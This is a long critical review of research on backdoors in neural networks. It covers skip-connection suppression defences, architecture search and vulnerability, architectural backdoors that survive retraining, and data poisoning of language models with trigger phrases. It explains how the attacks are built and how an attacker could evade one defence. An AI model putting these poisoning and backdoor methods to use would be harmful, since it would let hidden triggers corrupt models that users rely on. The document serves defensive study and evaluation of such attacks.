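Yang and colleagues tested for this dependence in networks with a BadNets or WaNet backdoor. They held the weights fixed and weakened the skip connection in one block at a time during inference by lowering γ, which tests whether the trigger's signal survives the forward pass. In some blocks, attack success rate (ASR) fell sooner than benign accuracy (BA) as γ shrank. The effect was strongest in what they call critical layers, such as blocks 2.1 and 3.1 in the middle of the network.

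They also report that different attacks had similar critical layers. The curves supporting this claim cover two attacks on one dataset and one architecture, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) used a different test to find layers that are especially important to a backdoor. They compared each layer's representations of triggered images with its representations of clean images from the target class, under six attacks on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. For every attack, the representations differed most at a layer in the second half of the network. This supports the idea that different attacks act at similar places in a network, but it doesn't show that a skip connection is responsible.

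Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, swapped layers between a clean network and a copy that they had trained further on poisoned data. In a plain five-layer network, replacing one fully connected layer of the backdoored copy with its clean version disabled the backdoor, and putting the backdoored version of that layer into the clean network was enough to make the trigger work. They found small sets of such layers in VGG19 and ResNet-18 too. A backdoor can therefore depend heavily on one layer even in a network with no skip connections, so finding a critical layer in ResNet-18 doesn't show that its skip connection is the critical part.

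### From observation to repair

Yang and colleagues turned the observation into a three-step defence for someone who has a suspect network and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger or the target class.

1. The defender makes up a trigger, poisons some of the clean images with it, and trains the suspect network on them. The defender then lowers γ in each block in turn and picks the block where the made-up trigger's ASR falls most sharply.
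2. In the suspect network, the defender sets γ to 0 in that block, which removes its skip connection. All the other blocks keep theirs.
3. The defender fine-tunes the weights of that block on clean images, to recover the accuracy lost in step 2.

Step 1 relies on the claim that attacks share critical layers. If the real backdoor depended on a different block than the made-up backdoor did, the defender would remove the wrong skip connection.

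They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, again with ResNet-18. The poisoning rate was 5%, and fine-tuning used 10% of the clean images for ten epochs (passes through the data). The four attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. The attacker distorts these images to make their real content harder to learn, which pushes the network towards relying on the trigger. BadNets and Blended used the same 3×3 patch, so the four attacks are less varied than they sound.

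### Did the backdoor go, or did the network break?

Yang and colleagues also ran suppression (step 2) and fine-tuning (step 3) separately. Each cell below gives BA and then ASR, in percent.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Suppression only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92.02 / 96.96 | 14.30 / 0.00 | 91.82 / 96.73 | 89.08 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 90.89 / 83.11 | 21.57 / 0.00 | 91.74 / 55.86 | 88.64 / 0.31 |
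| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 92.17 / 100 | 18.65 / 0.00 | 92.12 / 99.30 | 89.86 / 4.63 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.48 / 96.82 | 12.78 / 0.00 | 91.06 / 93.46 | 88.76 / 0.40 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 98.25 / 95.38 | 97.61 / 0.65 | 98.32 / 95.10 | 99.62 / 0.33 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 98.65 / 87.48 | 87.99 / 25.13 | 99.47 / 59.68 | 99.46 / 0.24 |
| GTSRB, label-consistent | 96.83 / 66.40 | 88.44 / 6.39 | 99.53 / 88.42 | 99.60 / 6.00 |
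| GTSRB, WaNet | 96.37 / 77.53 | 22.41 / 0.00 | 99.23 / 45.09 | 99.43 / 9.69 |

On CIFAR-10, suppression alone reduced ASR to zero for every attack, but BA fell to between 12.78% and 21.57%, where guessing would give 10%. The networks could barely classify images, so the zero ASR is not evidence about the trigger's route through them.

The BadNets result on GTSRB is quite different. With one skip connection missing, the patch almost never worked (ASR fell from 95.38% to 0.65%), but the network still recognised ordinary signs almost as well as before (BA fell from 98.25% to 97.61%). This is the study's best evidence that a trigger can depend on a skip connection more than normal classification does.

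Two other GTSRB results are partly selective. For the label-consistent attack, suppression lowered ASR by 60 points and BA by 8. For Blended, it lowered ASR by 62 points and BA by 11, but a quarter of the triggered images were still classified as the target class. For WaNet, BA fell to 22.41%. Overall, suppression was clearly selective in one of the eight cases and partly selective in two, and it severely damaged the network in the other five.

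The difference between the BadNets and WaNet results on GTSRB complicates the claim that attacks share critical layers. If the method removed the same skip connection from both networks, BA fell by less than a point in one and by 74 points in the other, so the damage depends heavily on the particular trained network. If it removed different connections, the attacks didn't share a critical layer on this dataset. Yang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

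Setting γ to 0 is also the harshest possible test. In some blocks, the CIFAR-10 curves show ASR falling before BA at gentler settings, so partial suppression may be selective there too. However, the selection rule picks the block with the steepest fall in ASR, whether or not BA falls with it, so it can easily pick a block whose removal ruins the whole network.

An experiment in *BeniFul* (Li, Zhang and Ma, 2024) suggests that damaging a backdoored network does not always lower ASR before accuracy. Li, Zhang and Ma randomly switched off 95% of the outputs of the fourth residual block in backdoored ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 33.4%, but ASR was still 94.3% for BadNets and 90.8% for WaNet. The opposite result on GTSRB, where ASR fell first, therefore needs a more specific explanation than that backdoors are fragile. The two studies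 differ in dataset, depth and position in the network, which limits the comparison.

Li, Zhang and Ma infer that the features of triggered images are sparse, meaning that few units carry the signal. Their numbers seem to point the other way. If the backdoor relied on three units, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For at least one to survive 94% of the time, the backdoor would need about 55 units, and more if a single survivor isn't enough. (The damaged network might also have assigned many clean images to the target class, which would inflate the ASR, and they don't report that share.)

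### Why fine-tuning works after suppression

Suppression followed by fine-tuning worked well in every case. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.96% to 0.31%, while benign accuracy (BA) fell only from 92.02% to 89.08%. Fine-tuning the same block with its skip connection in place left ASR at 96.73%. Both runs updated the same weights on clean images, so removing the skip connection must have caused the difference in ASR.

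It could have done so even if the trigger did not pass through it. A network with a BA of 92% makes few errors on clean images, so fine-tuning tends to change its weights only slightly. With a BA of 14%, nearly every image produces a large error, and fine-tuning has to retrain the block on clean data alone. The backdoor may disappear because this retraining replaces the old weights.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, offers some support for this explanation. It tested fine-tuning on clean images against the label-consistent attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of those images correctly, and fine-tuning did little. At a rate of 10%, the network started at 92% accuracy, and fine-tuning changed its activations far more and weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning should change the activations even more in a network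 that starts at 14%.

This explanation can't apply to BadNets on GTSRB, where suppression had removed nearly all of the backdoor before any fine-tuning. For the CIFAR-10 results, it is at least as plausible as the idea that suppression blocks the trigger's route to the output. Resetting the block's weights to random values, keeping the skip connection, and then fine-tuning would help to distinguish the two explanations.

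### Comparison with other repairs

Yang and colleagues compared their method with several others that also use a small set of clean images. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) searches for a clean model along a path between two sets of weights. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the suspect network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. Each table cell again shows BA first, then ASR.

| Dataset and attack | Fine-tuning all layers | MCR | NAD | Suppression and fine-tuning |
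|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.66 / 96.31 | 84.00 / 0.80 | 90.66 / 0.94 | 89.08 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 91.76 / 0.81 | 82.51 / 0.71 | 90.00 / 0.86 | 88.64 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 91.80 / 86.79 | 84.13 / 6.15 | 90.20 / 17.72 | 89.86 / 4.63 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 90.98 / 62.18 | 87.77 / 14.28 | 90.09 / 11.34 | 88.76 / 0.40 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 99.78 / 22.11 | 98.50 / 0.16 | 96.91 / 0.46 | 99.62 / 0.33 |
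| GTSRB, Blended | 99.62 / 2.74 | 98.38 / 0.11 | 97.09 / 0.21 | 99.46 / 0.24 |
| GTSRB, label-consistent | 99.68 / 57.22 | 95.85 / 0.03 | 96.58 / 0.00 | 99.60 / 6.00 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 99.60 / 11.32 | 96.78 / 0.00 | 97.12 / 37.88 | 99.43 / 9.69 |

The new method outperformed the others most clearly against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where it reduced ASR to 0.40% and the others left it above 11%. On GTSRB, MCR reduced ASR further than the new method for all four attacks, but its BA was one to four points lower. Fine-tuning all layers removed the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 and gave a higher BA than any other repair in the table. Defenders can therefore remove most of these backdoors without modifying skip connections.

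Fine-tuning only the final fully connected layers had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, leaving the attack success rate (ASR) for BadNets at 97.41%. The GTSRB entry for this method against Blended repeats the CIFAR-10 figures exactly, which is probably a copying error.

A variant of the new method sets γ to the value that worked best on the made-up trigger instead of to 0. This gave slightly higher BA on CIFAR-10, such as 90.04% for BadNets, but ASR was also a little higher for every attack on both datasets, reaching 12.83% for WaNet on GTSRB. The results barely changed for any γ below 0.1, and about four epochs of fine-tuning were enough.

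### Controls that are still missing

To attribute the effect to skip connections, an experimenter would also need to suppress the residual branch of the same block by the same amount. If ASR fell just as far, the block as a whole would matter, rather than its skip connection in particular. Veit and colleagues found that removing one residual branch from a clean 110-layer network barely affects its accuracy, but this may not hold for ResNet-18, which has only eight blocks. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of suppression in a backdoored ResNet-18.

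The study also tests only ResNet-18. DenseNet would be an interesting second case, because it has so many direct connections that losing one might matter much less.

Yang and colleagues also didn't measure the share of triggered images that return to their true class, which *BackdoorBench* calls "robust accuracy". The GTSRB network probably classified most of these images correctly after suppression, since its BA was 97.61%.

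The experiments also didn't include an attacker who expects the defence. An attacker who controls the training could set γ to 0 in a randomly chosen block at each step, so that the network learns to respond to the trigger with any one skip connection missing. The training experiment suggests this would work, since networks learned the backdoor even when every skip connection was weak. Suppression alone probably wouldn't remove such a backdoor, though fine-tuning might.

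No direct replication appears to have followed. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024), Li, Yu and Yi described the effect of residual connections on backdoor behaviour as "still unexplored". In a small check, they found that a trigger activated almost the same channels in each of the last two blocks of a backdoored ResNet-18. A skip connection would produce this pattern because it adds each channel of a block's input to the same-numbered channel of its output. Without skip connections, there would be no particular reason for the channel numbers to match. But skip connections treat signals from ordinary image features in the same way, so the match doesn't show that triggers depend on skip connections more than other features do.

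They also found that channels important to the backdoor had strong weights from similar channels in the previous layer. These are convolution weights, so the residual branches probably also help carry or amplify the signal.

*BackdoorBench* compares VGG19 with two networks that have skip connections, a ResNet-18 variant and ConvNeXt. A neuron's score is the share of triggered images among those that activate it most, drawn from a set that is half clean and half triggered. A layer's score is the highest score among its neurons. Layer scores were fairly stable in the networks with skip connections, but in VGG19 they varied widely and were sometimes very low even in the last layers. As a preliminary explanation, *BackdoorBench* suggests that residual connections "may amplify the backdoor activation in forward pass".

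The scores closely tracked ASR, though, so a low score may only mean that VGG19 never learned that trigger well. VGG19 generally had a lower ASR for WaNet and two other attacks whose effect depends on the image, but BadNets worked especially well on it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skip connections amplify backdoors in general. VGG19 also differs from the other two networks in more than its lack of skip connections. A cleaner test would change only the connections, as researchers have begun to do with architectures found by automated search.

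## Experiments that change depth and skip connections before training

In neural architecture search, a program chooses a network's layers and connections instead of an engineer. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, found that networks designed this way were easier to backdoor than hand-designed ones. They then built three versions of one searched design, one deeper, one without skip connections, and one with both changes, and attacked each version. Changing the design before training tests what skip connections contribute while a network is learning, which weakening them in a trained network can't do.

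### How a search ends up with so many skip connections

The searches in this study design a small module called a cell, and the full network is a stack of copies of that cell. A cell has input nodes (usually two) that receive the outputs of earlier cells, a few intermediate nodes, and an output node that combines the intermediate results. Each link between nodes applies one operation, which the search selects from ten options, including several convolutions, two kinds of pooling and a skip connection.

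DARTS, a widely used search method, starts with every operation on every link and mixes their outputs. Operation o gets the share

exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o')

where the sum runs over all the operations on that link. DARTS adjusts the numbers α by gradient descent while it trains the network's ordinary weights. At the end it keeps the operation with the largest α on each link. Training the weights fully before every adjustment would take far too long, so DARTS takes a single training step instead. In effect it rates designs by how they perform early in training.

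A skip connection has nothing to learn, so it passes on a usable signal from the first training step, when the convolution beside it is still close to random. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) analyses a link with only these two operations and shows that the ideal α for the skip connection grows with the convolution's error. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) adds average pooling as a third option and shows that the ideal α then increases with the errors of both alternatives. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) provides experimental support. It compared cells in which 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the operations were skip connections, and those with more of them learned CIFAR-10 faster.

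Cells found by architecture search also tend to be wide and shallow, with many intermediate nodes attached directly to the inputs. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that these cells learn faster than randomly rewired versions.

Specialists treat the glut of skip connections as a bias to correct. One remedy in the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) is to ignore α at the end and keep the operation whose removal would lower accuracy most. (An attacker could also run a search that seeks vulnerable architectures on purpose, but the searches here aimed only at performance.)

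### Searched networks against hand-designed ones

Pang and colleagues compared ten networks, each from a different search method, with seven designed by hand. One of the search methods picks cells at random. The hand-designed networks were VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and four newer related designs. The researchers trained all 17 for 600 epochs on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and a 60-class subset of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the networks found by search reached 96.7% to 97.2% accuracy, and the hand-designed ones reached 95.1% to 96.8%.

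The backdoor attack was TrojanNN. The attacker starts from a clean trained network, chooses a few of its neurons, and optimises the trigger's pixels to activate them strongly. The attacker then retrains the network to link this trigger to the target class. The experiments used a partly transparent 3×3 patch, optimised to activate two neurons in the second-to-last layer.

On CIFAR-10, ASR was close to 100% for most of the searched networks, and the attack lowered their BA by less than three points. The attack was also more effective against searched networks on the other two datasets. When Pang and colleagues varied the number of target neurons from one to four, the gap in ASR was widest with one target neuron, the setting that restricts the attacker most.

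Skip connections alone can't explain the gap, because every hand-designed network except VGG has them, and DenseNet has far more than a typical searched cell. The number per cell isn't an obvious explanation either. Among the nine non-random search methods, SNAS produced a cell with four skip connections and a depth of 2 (the longest path from input to output crosses two links), while DrNAS produced a cell with one skip connection and a depth of 4. Yet Pang and colleagues describe the backdoor results for the searched networks as fairly consistent, except for the random cells. With ASR near its maximum, though, real differences between the cells could be hard to see.

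The random cells are the more useful comparison because they come from the same set of options but weren't selected for fast learning. They didn't fit the pattern, which suggests that the selection matters. Pang and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

### Does fast learning make a network vulnerable?

They attribute this to two properties that help a network train quickly and also help an attacker. In a searched network, the loss changes smoothly as the weights change, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. The gradient also varies little from image to image, so a small batch gives a reliable estimate of it. Before training, this variance was more than 100 times smaller in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones, although it grew as they trained.

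For ordinary poisoning, where the attacker gives some training images random wrong labels, they connect these properties to vulnerability through a known bound. After T training steps the expected excess loss is at most

(D² + σ² Σ η_t²) / Σ (2η_t − K η_t²)

where η_t is the size of step t, D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, σ² is the gradient variance, and K limits how fast the gradient can change. Smaller σ and K lower the bound, so the network should fit its training data more closely, wrong labels included. However, D also depends on the architecture, and they don't compare it across networks.

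An attack on pixels needs the loss to be smooth with respect to the image, and Pang and colleagues try to prove that this follows from smoothness in the weights. But their proof relies on two conditions that contradict each other. It requires the absolute values of the weights in each row of the first layer to add up to no more than 1/√n, where n is the number of input values. It also assumes that the squares of those weights add up to 1, which means the absolute values add up to at least 1. Their plots of the loss around individual images are better evidence, and the loss does look smoother for the searched networks.

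Pang and colleagues only sketch the backdoor argument, omitting the detailed analysis for lack of space. They argue that a network vulnerable to both adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning should also be vulnerable to backdoors, because a backdoor attack both perturbs the input and pollutes the training data.

Their argument about width is also hard to reconcile with later theory. They explain why wide cells learn fast by citing work showing that an infinitely wide network trains like a linear model. In that limit the network's features stay frozen, and Seddik and Seddik found that a network with frozen features needs a stronger trigger. Real cells are far from infinitely wide, but the result in that limit counts against the explanation.

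In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that short routes learn triggers early. They added a two-layer branch that ran straight from the image to the classifier of a 16-layer network, and averaged the two outputs. Under five attacks, the branch had a higher ASR and a lower BA than the deep layers during the first epochs. Triggered images initially produced equally strong error signals in both. By the sixth epoch, the branch's signal was over 20 times stronger than the deep layers' for BadNets, and over 1,000 times stronger for two attacks that leave the labels correct. For clean images, the two signals stayed about equally strong.

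The branch also contained an attention step that highlights small regions of the image, so its shallowness may not fully explain its advantage. When Zhu and colleagues left out the extra training terms that their defence uses to keep the two parts apart, the deep network also learned the trigger despite the branch's head start, finishing with an ASR of 99.91% for BadNets. A short route can therefore help a network learn a trigger faster without being necessary for it.

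### One cell, rebuilt three ways

The controlled test used the DARTS cell on CIFAR-10, again with TrojanNN. Pang and colleagues deepened the cell by rearranging its links so that the longest path contained five. They removed skip connections by replacing each one with a 3×3 convolution.

| Cell | ASR | Loss of BA from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 2.7 points |
| Skip connections replaced | 98.8% | 3.0 points |
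| Deeper | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
| Deeper, skip connections replaced | 84.2% | 4.6 points |

Replacing the skip connections in the original cell lowered ASR by only 1.1 points. Deepening the cell lowered ASR by 9.5 points and made the attack reduce BA more, which gives a defender a slightly better chance of noticing it. With both changes, the trigger still worked on more than five in six images.

The two changes together lowered ASR by 15.7 points, more than the 10.6-point sum of their separate effects. This seems to suggest that skip connections matter more in deeper cells, but the answer depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. If each ASR comes from 1,000 test images, as in the main comparison, the attack failed on 1 image with the original cell, 12 with the skip connections replaced, 96 with the deeper cell and 158 with both changes. Replacing skip connections therefore added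 more failures in the deeper cell (62 against 11) but multiplied them by less (1.6 against 12). The original cell's ASR of 99.9% is so close to the maximum that either comparison is defensible.

A difference of 62 failures in 1,000 is too large to blame on the choice of test images, but Pang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so random variation in training can't be ruled out. They also tested only one search framework, and they give the original cell's depth as 3 in a table but 2 in the text.

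Each change also altered more than one property of the cell. Replacing a skip connection with a 3×3 convolution removes a direct copy, but it also adds weights and therefore capacity. The convolution sits on the same link, so a short route through the cell stays short. Deepening the cell lengthens the routes, but it also makes the cell narrower because fewer nodes attach directly to the inputs. The longer routes may be why depth had the larger effect, which would fit the finding of Wang, Mo and colleagues that short routes of any kind help attackers design adversarial examples.

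TrojanNN uses gradients to design its trigger, with the same optimiser that Pang and colleagues used to make adversarial examples. Those adversarial examples involve no backdoor, but their success at pushing an image into its least likely class still fell from 86.7% to 65.6% with both changes to the cell. The deeper network may therefore have given the attacker poorer gradients and hence a worse trigger. A fixed BadNets patch would have removed this possibility. Without that test, the drop in ASR is weak evidence about whether a given trigger reaches the output.

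Both changes, especially the added depth, made the network more vulnerable to ordinary label poisoning, so it lost more accuracy when some of its training labels were wrong. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cell has more difficulty fitting both poisoned and clean data. Their sketch of why searched networks are vulnerable to backdoors treats a backdoor as a combination of an adversarial example and ordinary poisoning. The results don't fit this sketch neatly, because the rebuilt cells were more resistant to adversarial examples but less resistant to poisoning.

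### Adding layers, width or parameters

No later study seems to have repeated the DARTS test, but several have compared networks of different sizes. Those that add layers to a ResNet report conflicting effects on ASR. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), the attacker plants a backdoor by changing every weight in a trained network by no more than a small limit. With a limit of 0.005, ASR was almost 100% for all three ResNets tested, but with a limit of 0.002, the deeper ones were more vulnerable. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor through the rounding of weights during model compression. Under the same settings, ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.77% for ResNet-18 to 70.76% for ResNet-34.

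The rounding study attributes this fall to the residual structure of ResNets. But both networks have that structure, and the deeper one has 16 blocks while the other has eight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skip connections from that of depth. Also, neither attack relies on poisoned training data. An attacker who edits weights has more of them to edit in a deeper network, which might help whether or not the network would learn a trigger easily.

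Many comparisons can't detect an effect of depth because the attack almost always succeeds on every architecture tested. *SPA* (2025), a study of federated learning, reports an ASR above 98% for ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG11, VGG19 and MobileNet-V2, so the results for these architectures can differ by less than two percentage points.

Results for width and total capacity are more consistent. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves, for its formal model of poisoning, that an attacker can plant a backdoor only if the class of models has spare capacity to memorise extra patterns on top of the correct classifier, and that this spare capacity is enough for a backdoor to exist. Experiments in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) fit this. The attacker easily inserted a backdoor into a text model when its internal vectors had 100 or more dimensions. Smaller models were harder to backdoor, but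 they were also worse at their main task.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on ImageNet with BadNets patches. At a poisoning rate of 1%, ASR was 0.19% for the "tiny" model, 0.15% for the "small" one and 97.02% for the "base" one. At 10%, ASR was between 97% and 99% for all three. In their standard forms these models all have 12 blocks and differ in width, so this is close to a test of width alone. The two narrower models needed more poisoned examples than the base model to learn the trigger, a difference that testing only at 10% would have missed.

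Size can also affect how much results vary between runs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) scored attacks on models that learn to match images with text. Repeated attacks on a small model sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, while attacks on a model with 30 million parameters always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. When scores vary as much as the small model's did, a single run per architecture could rank two designs wrongly, which is a reason for caution about the DARTS figures.

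Larger language models are usually easier to backdoor. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) fine-tuned hardware-design code models on poisoned data, and average ASR was 78.63% with 0.5 billion parameters and 94.23% with 14 billion. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found the same general trend across several model families, but it appeared to reverse in Gemma-2.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of model size in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and three random seeds per setting. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents weren't enough, but 250 worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times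 as much clean text as the smallest. They also halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes, which made little difference.

The larger models learned the backdoor at a lower poisoning rate, which is consistent with their being better at picking up rare patterns. But they had both more layers and more width, so the result doesn't separate the effects of depth and width. All the models are transformers with skip connections throughout, so the result also doesn't show what would happen without skip connections.

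### Two ways of doing without skip connections

The DARTS result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues, who weakened every skip connection in a ResNet-18 during training and saw almost no change in ASR or BA. Their triggers were fixed in advance, so TrojanNN's use of gradients can't explain both results. In both experiments, the network could still learn to carry the trigger's signal through its convolutions.

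The only sign of a larger effect during training is the 6.2-point fall in ASR when Pang and colleagues replaced the skip connections in the deeper cell. ResNet-18 is shallow, so Yang and colleagues may have tested skip connections where they matter least. A reasonable next step would be to repeat their experiment in a ResNet with 50 or 100 layers, at a low poisoning rate and with several runs. The experiment would have to track BA closely, because a network that deep with weak skip connections might fail to learn ordinary images, not just the trigger.

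## Attacks that build the trigger's route into the architecture

In the experiments so far, the attacker planted the backdoor in the weights of an architecture that someone else had designed for accuracy. An attacker who supplies the architecture can instead alter it to help the trigger reach the output, or add a separate route for the trigger. A successful attack shows that this particular design can carry a trigger to the output, but not that ordinary skip connections do the same. Testing that would require comparing an ordinary network with one that has no skip connections.

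### One altered skip connection

*BadRes* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes the skip connection in only one block of a vision transformer, so that the block computes f(x) − αx instead of f(x) + x, with α at 0.5 in the main experiments. The attacker then poisons 10% of the training data and trains the network as usual, so the attack is a BadNets backdoor in a modified architecture.

The trigger is a two-colour grid of 16 by 16 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 224 by 224 picture, so it fills exactly one of the 196 tiles that the transformer turns into tokens. The table compares the altered ViT with an unaltered one that has an ordinary BadNets backdoor. Each cell shows BA and then ASR, in percent, averaged over four such grids. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes. The ImageNet test used a sample of 10,000 training images.

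| Dataset | BadRes | BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.42 / 97.67 | 99.26 / 99.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.37 / 95.96 | 91.99 / 95.57 |
| Food-101 | 83.43 / 98.57 | 79.60 / 86.80 |
| ImageNet | 90.67 / 100 | 87.80 / 84.28 |
| Average | 91.47 / 98.05 | 89.66 / 91.60 |

The altered block raised average ASR by about 6.5 points, but nearly all of the gain came from Food-101 and ImageNet. A Blended trigger, which is spread over the whole picture, averaged 97.11% ASR without any change to the architecture. He, Chen and colleagues also attacked two other transformers on ImageNet, where the altered block raised ASR from 75.9% to 100% in DeiT and from 73.86% to 90.67% in BEiT. However, BEiT's BA was 83% with the altered block, compared with 87.88% with BadNets.

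The gap widened when they fine-tuned the ViT on clean images. With the altered block, ASR stayed above 90% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It fell to about 40% for BadNets, and to 23.4% and 19.81% respectively for Blended. The altered block stayed in place during fine-tuning. They didn't test a defender who restores the normal connection first, which anyone who compared the network's code with the standard version could try.

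ASR also depended on which block He, Chen and colleagues altered. It was close to 100% unless they altered one of the last two. Altering the last block reduced it to below 60% on ImageNet and below 70% on Food-101, well under what BadNets achieved with no alteration. They suggest that the network has already extracted the correct features before the last block, so that block can't shift them much. That could explain why altering it doesn't help the attack, but it doesn't explain why the attack does worse than BadNets.

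### Are skip connections the weakness?

He, Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack reveals a "fundamental weakness" in residual connections. They argue that skip connections preserve the trigger's features and the altered block amplifies them. But the new term multiplies everything in x by −α, including the image's ordinary content. If the block amplifies the trigger in particular, the branch f must have learned to do so from the poisoned data.

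They also varied α from 0.2 to 0.8, but ASR barely changed, going from 100% to 99.75% on ImageNet and from 98.71% to 98.01% on Food-101. If the reversed connection were responsible for the attack's success, quadrupling its strength ought to matter. They did not test α = 0, which removes the skip connection from the block. Since ASR barely varied with α, it might be just as high there. The experiment would then show that removing a skip connection helps the attacker, which is the opposite of the claim.

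It is also unclear what f covers. The paper's algorithm gives each transformer layer one skip connection, but a standard layer contains two. If f stands for a whole standard layer, its output already contains x, and subtracting half of x leaves a normal skip connection at half strength. *BadRes* would then resemble Yang and colleagues' training with weakened skip connections, which barely changed ASR.

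All the networks in the study have skip connections in their other blocks, so the study can't show that networks without skip connections are safer. To separate the roles of x and f, He, Chen and colleagues trained a comparison structure in which the altered block computes x − βf(x). BA fell to between 17% and 34%, while ASR was between 67% and 81%. They interpret the ASR as evidence that x keeps the trigger's features.

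However, these networks misclassify most clean images, and the paper defines ASR in two ways. The text refers to images that the model assigns to the target class, but the formula counts all "misclassified samples". Under the formula, a network with a BA of 17.48% would have an ASR of about 82.5% even without a backdoor. The reported ASR for that network is 80.93%. On ImageNet, all four ASRs are within nine percentage points of the error rate on clean images, and they rise as BA falls. On Food-101, the ASRs are five to ten points below the error rate. The comparison may therefore show only that the networks classify images poorly.

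### A route that training can't remove

An architectural backdoor is part of the model's definition and doesn't depend on its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes one built into two plain networks, VGG-11 and AlexNet. An added connection runs from the input image, past the convolution layers, to a late pooling layer. A fixed detector on this connection outputs almost nothing for ordinary images. When it detects a 3×3 checkerboard, it adds values large enough to swamp the signal from the convolution layers.

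In the 2023 conference version by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the attacker can't control the weights once the user has the model. The user can discard them and train from scratch on clean data. The attack is untargeted, so it makes the network give wrong answers, but the attacker can't choose which wrong answers it gives.

To test persistence, the researchers planted backdoors in VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by poisoning the data, editing the weights directly, or building the trigger's route into the architecture. They then reset all the weights to random values and trained the networks on photographs of 12 celebrities, with 50 runs per attack. The first two backdoors disappeared because they had existed only in the old weights. In the networks with the added route, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing, and one network gave every face with the trigger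 the same label.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues add a bypass because an attacker who doesn't know the weights can't predict what a checkerboard will look like after several convolution layers, so the detector has to read the original image. A trigger's signal can pass through those layers without a bypass if the weights have been trained to carry it. In their CIFAR-10 test without retraining, the trigger reduced accuracy to 10.1% with BadNets and 10.0% with the bypass.

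The route persists because it contains nothing that training can change. But the detector must rarely respond to clean images, or later layers can learn to compute the same output and subtract it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also modified DARTS to search for architectures that respond to a trigger and are built from ordinary trainable operations. The effects were small, and fine-tuning removed them within a few epochs, except for triggers with pixel values that real images can't have.

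Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, extended the method to arbitrary triggers and to attacks with a chosen target class. They distinguish three routes for the signal:

- A separate path bypasses the network's own layers.
- A shared path changes the network's representation of the image, and the network's own layers carry the result forward.
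- An interleaved path leaves and rejoins the network several times.

Two kinds of detector, each with a targeted and an untargeted version, bring the total to 12 types of backdoor. Langford and colleagues built all 12 into ResNet-18 and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. Every type had an ASR of 100% and no loss of BA. When they trained a backdoored network and a clean one from the same random seed, the final weights were identical bit for bit, because the detector never responds to clean training data and so doesn't influence training. A defender who inspects only the weights will therefore find nothing.

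The shared path is the most relevant to whether a trigger reaches the output, because its signal has to pass through trained layers. In the untargeted version, the backdoor destroys the image's content, so no signal needs to survive. The targeted version is harder because it has to produce a signal that the network will assign to the target class regardless of its learned weights. Both implementations of this version needed over 100 lines of code, compared with a median of nine across the 12 types, and one made the network about 115 times slower. Poisoning avoids this difficulty because training adapts the layers to the trigger.

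Langford and colleagues prove that their backdoors can survive any amount of retraining, but the proof assumes that the surrounding architecture stays the same. In one experiment, they placed a trainable layer before the network and another after it. This lowered accuracy slightly but disrupted the backdoors, because the first layer distorts the trigger before it reaches the detector.

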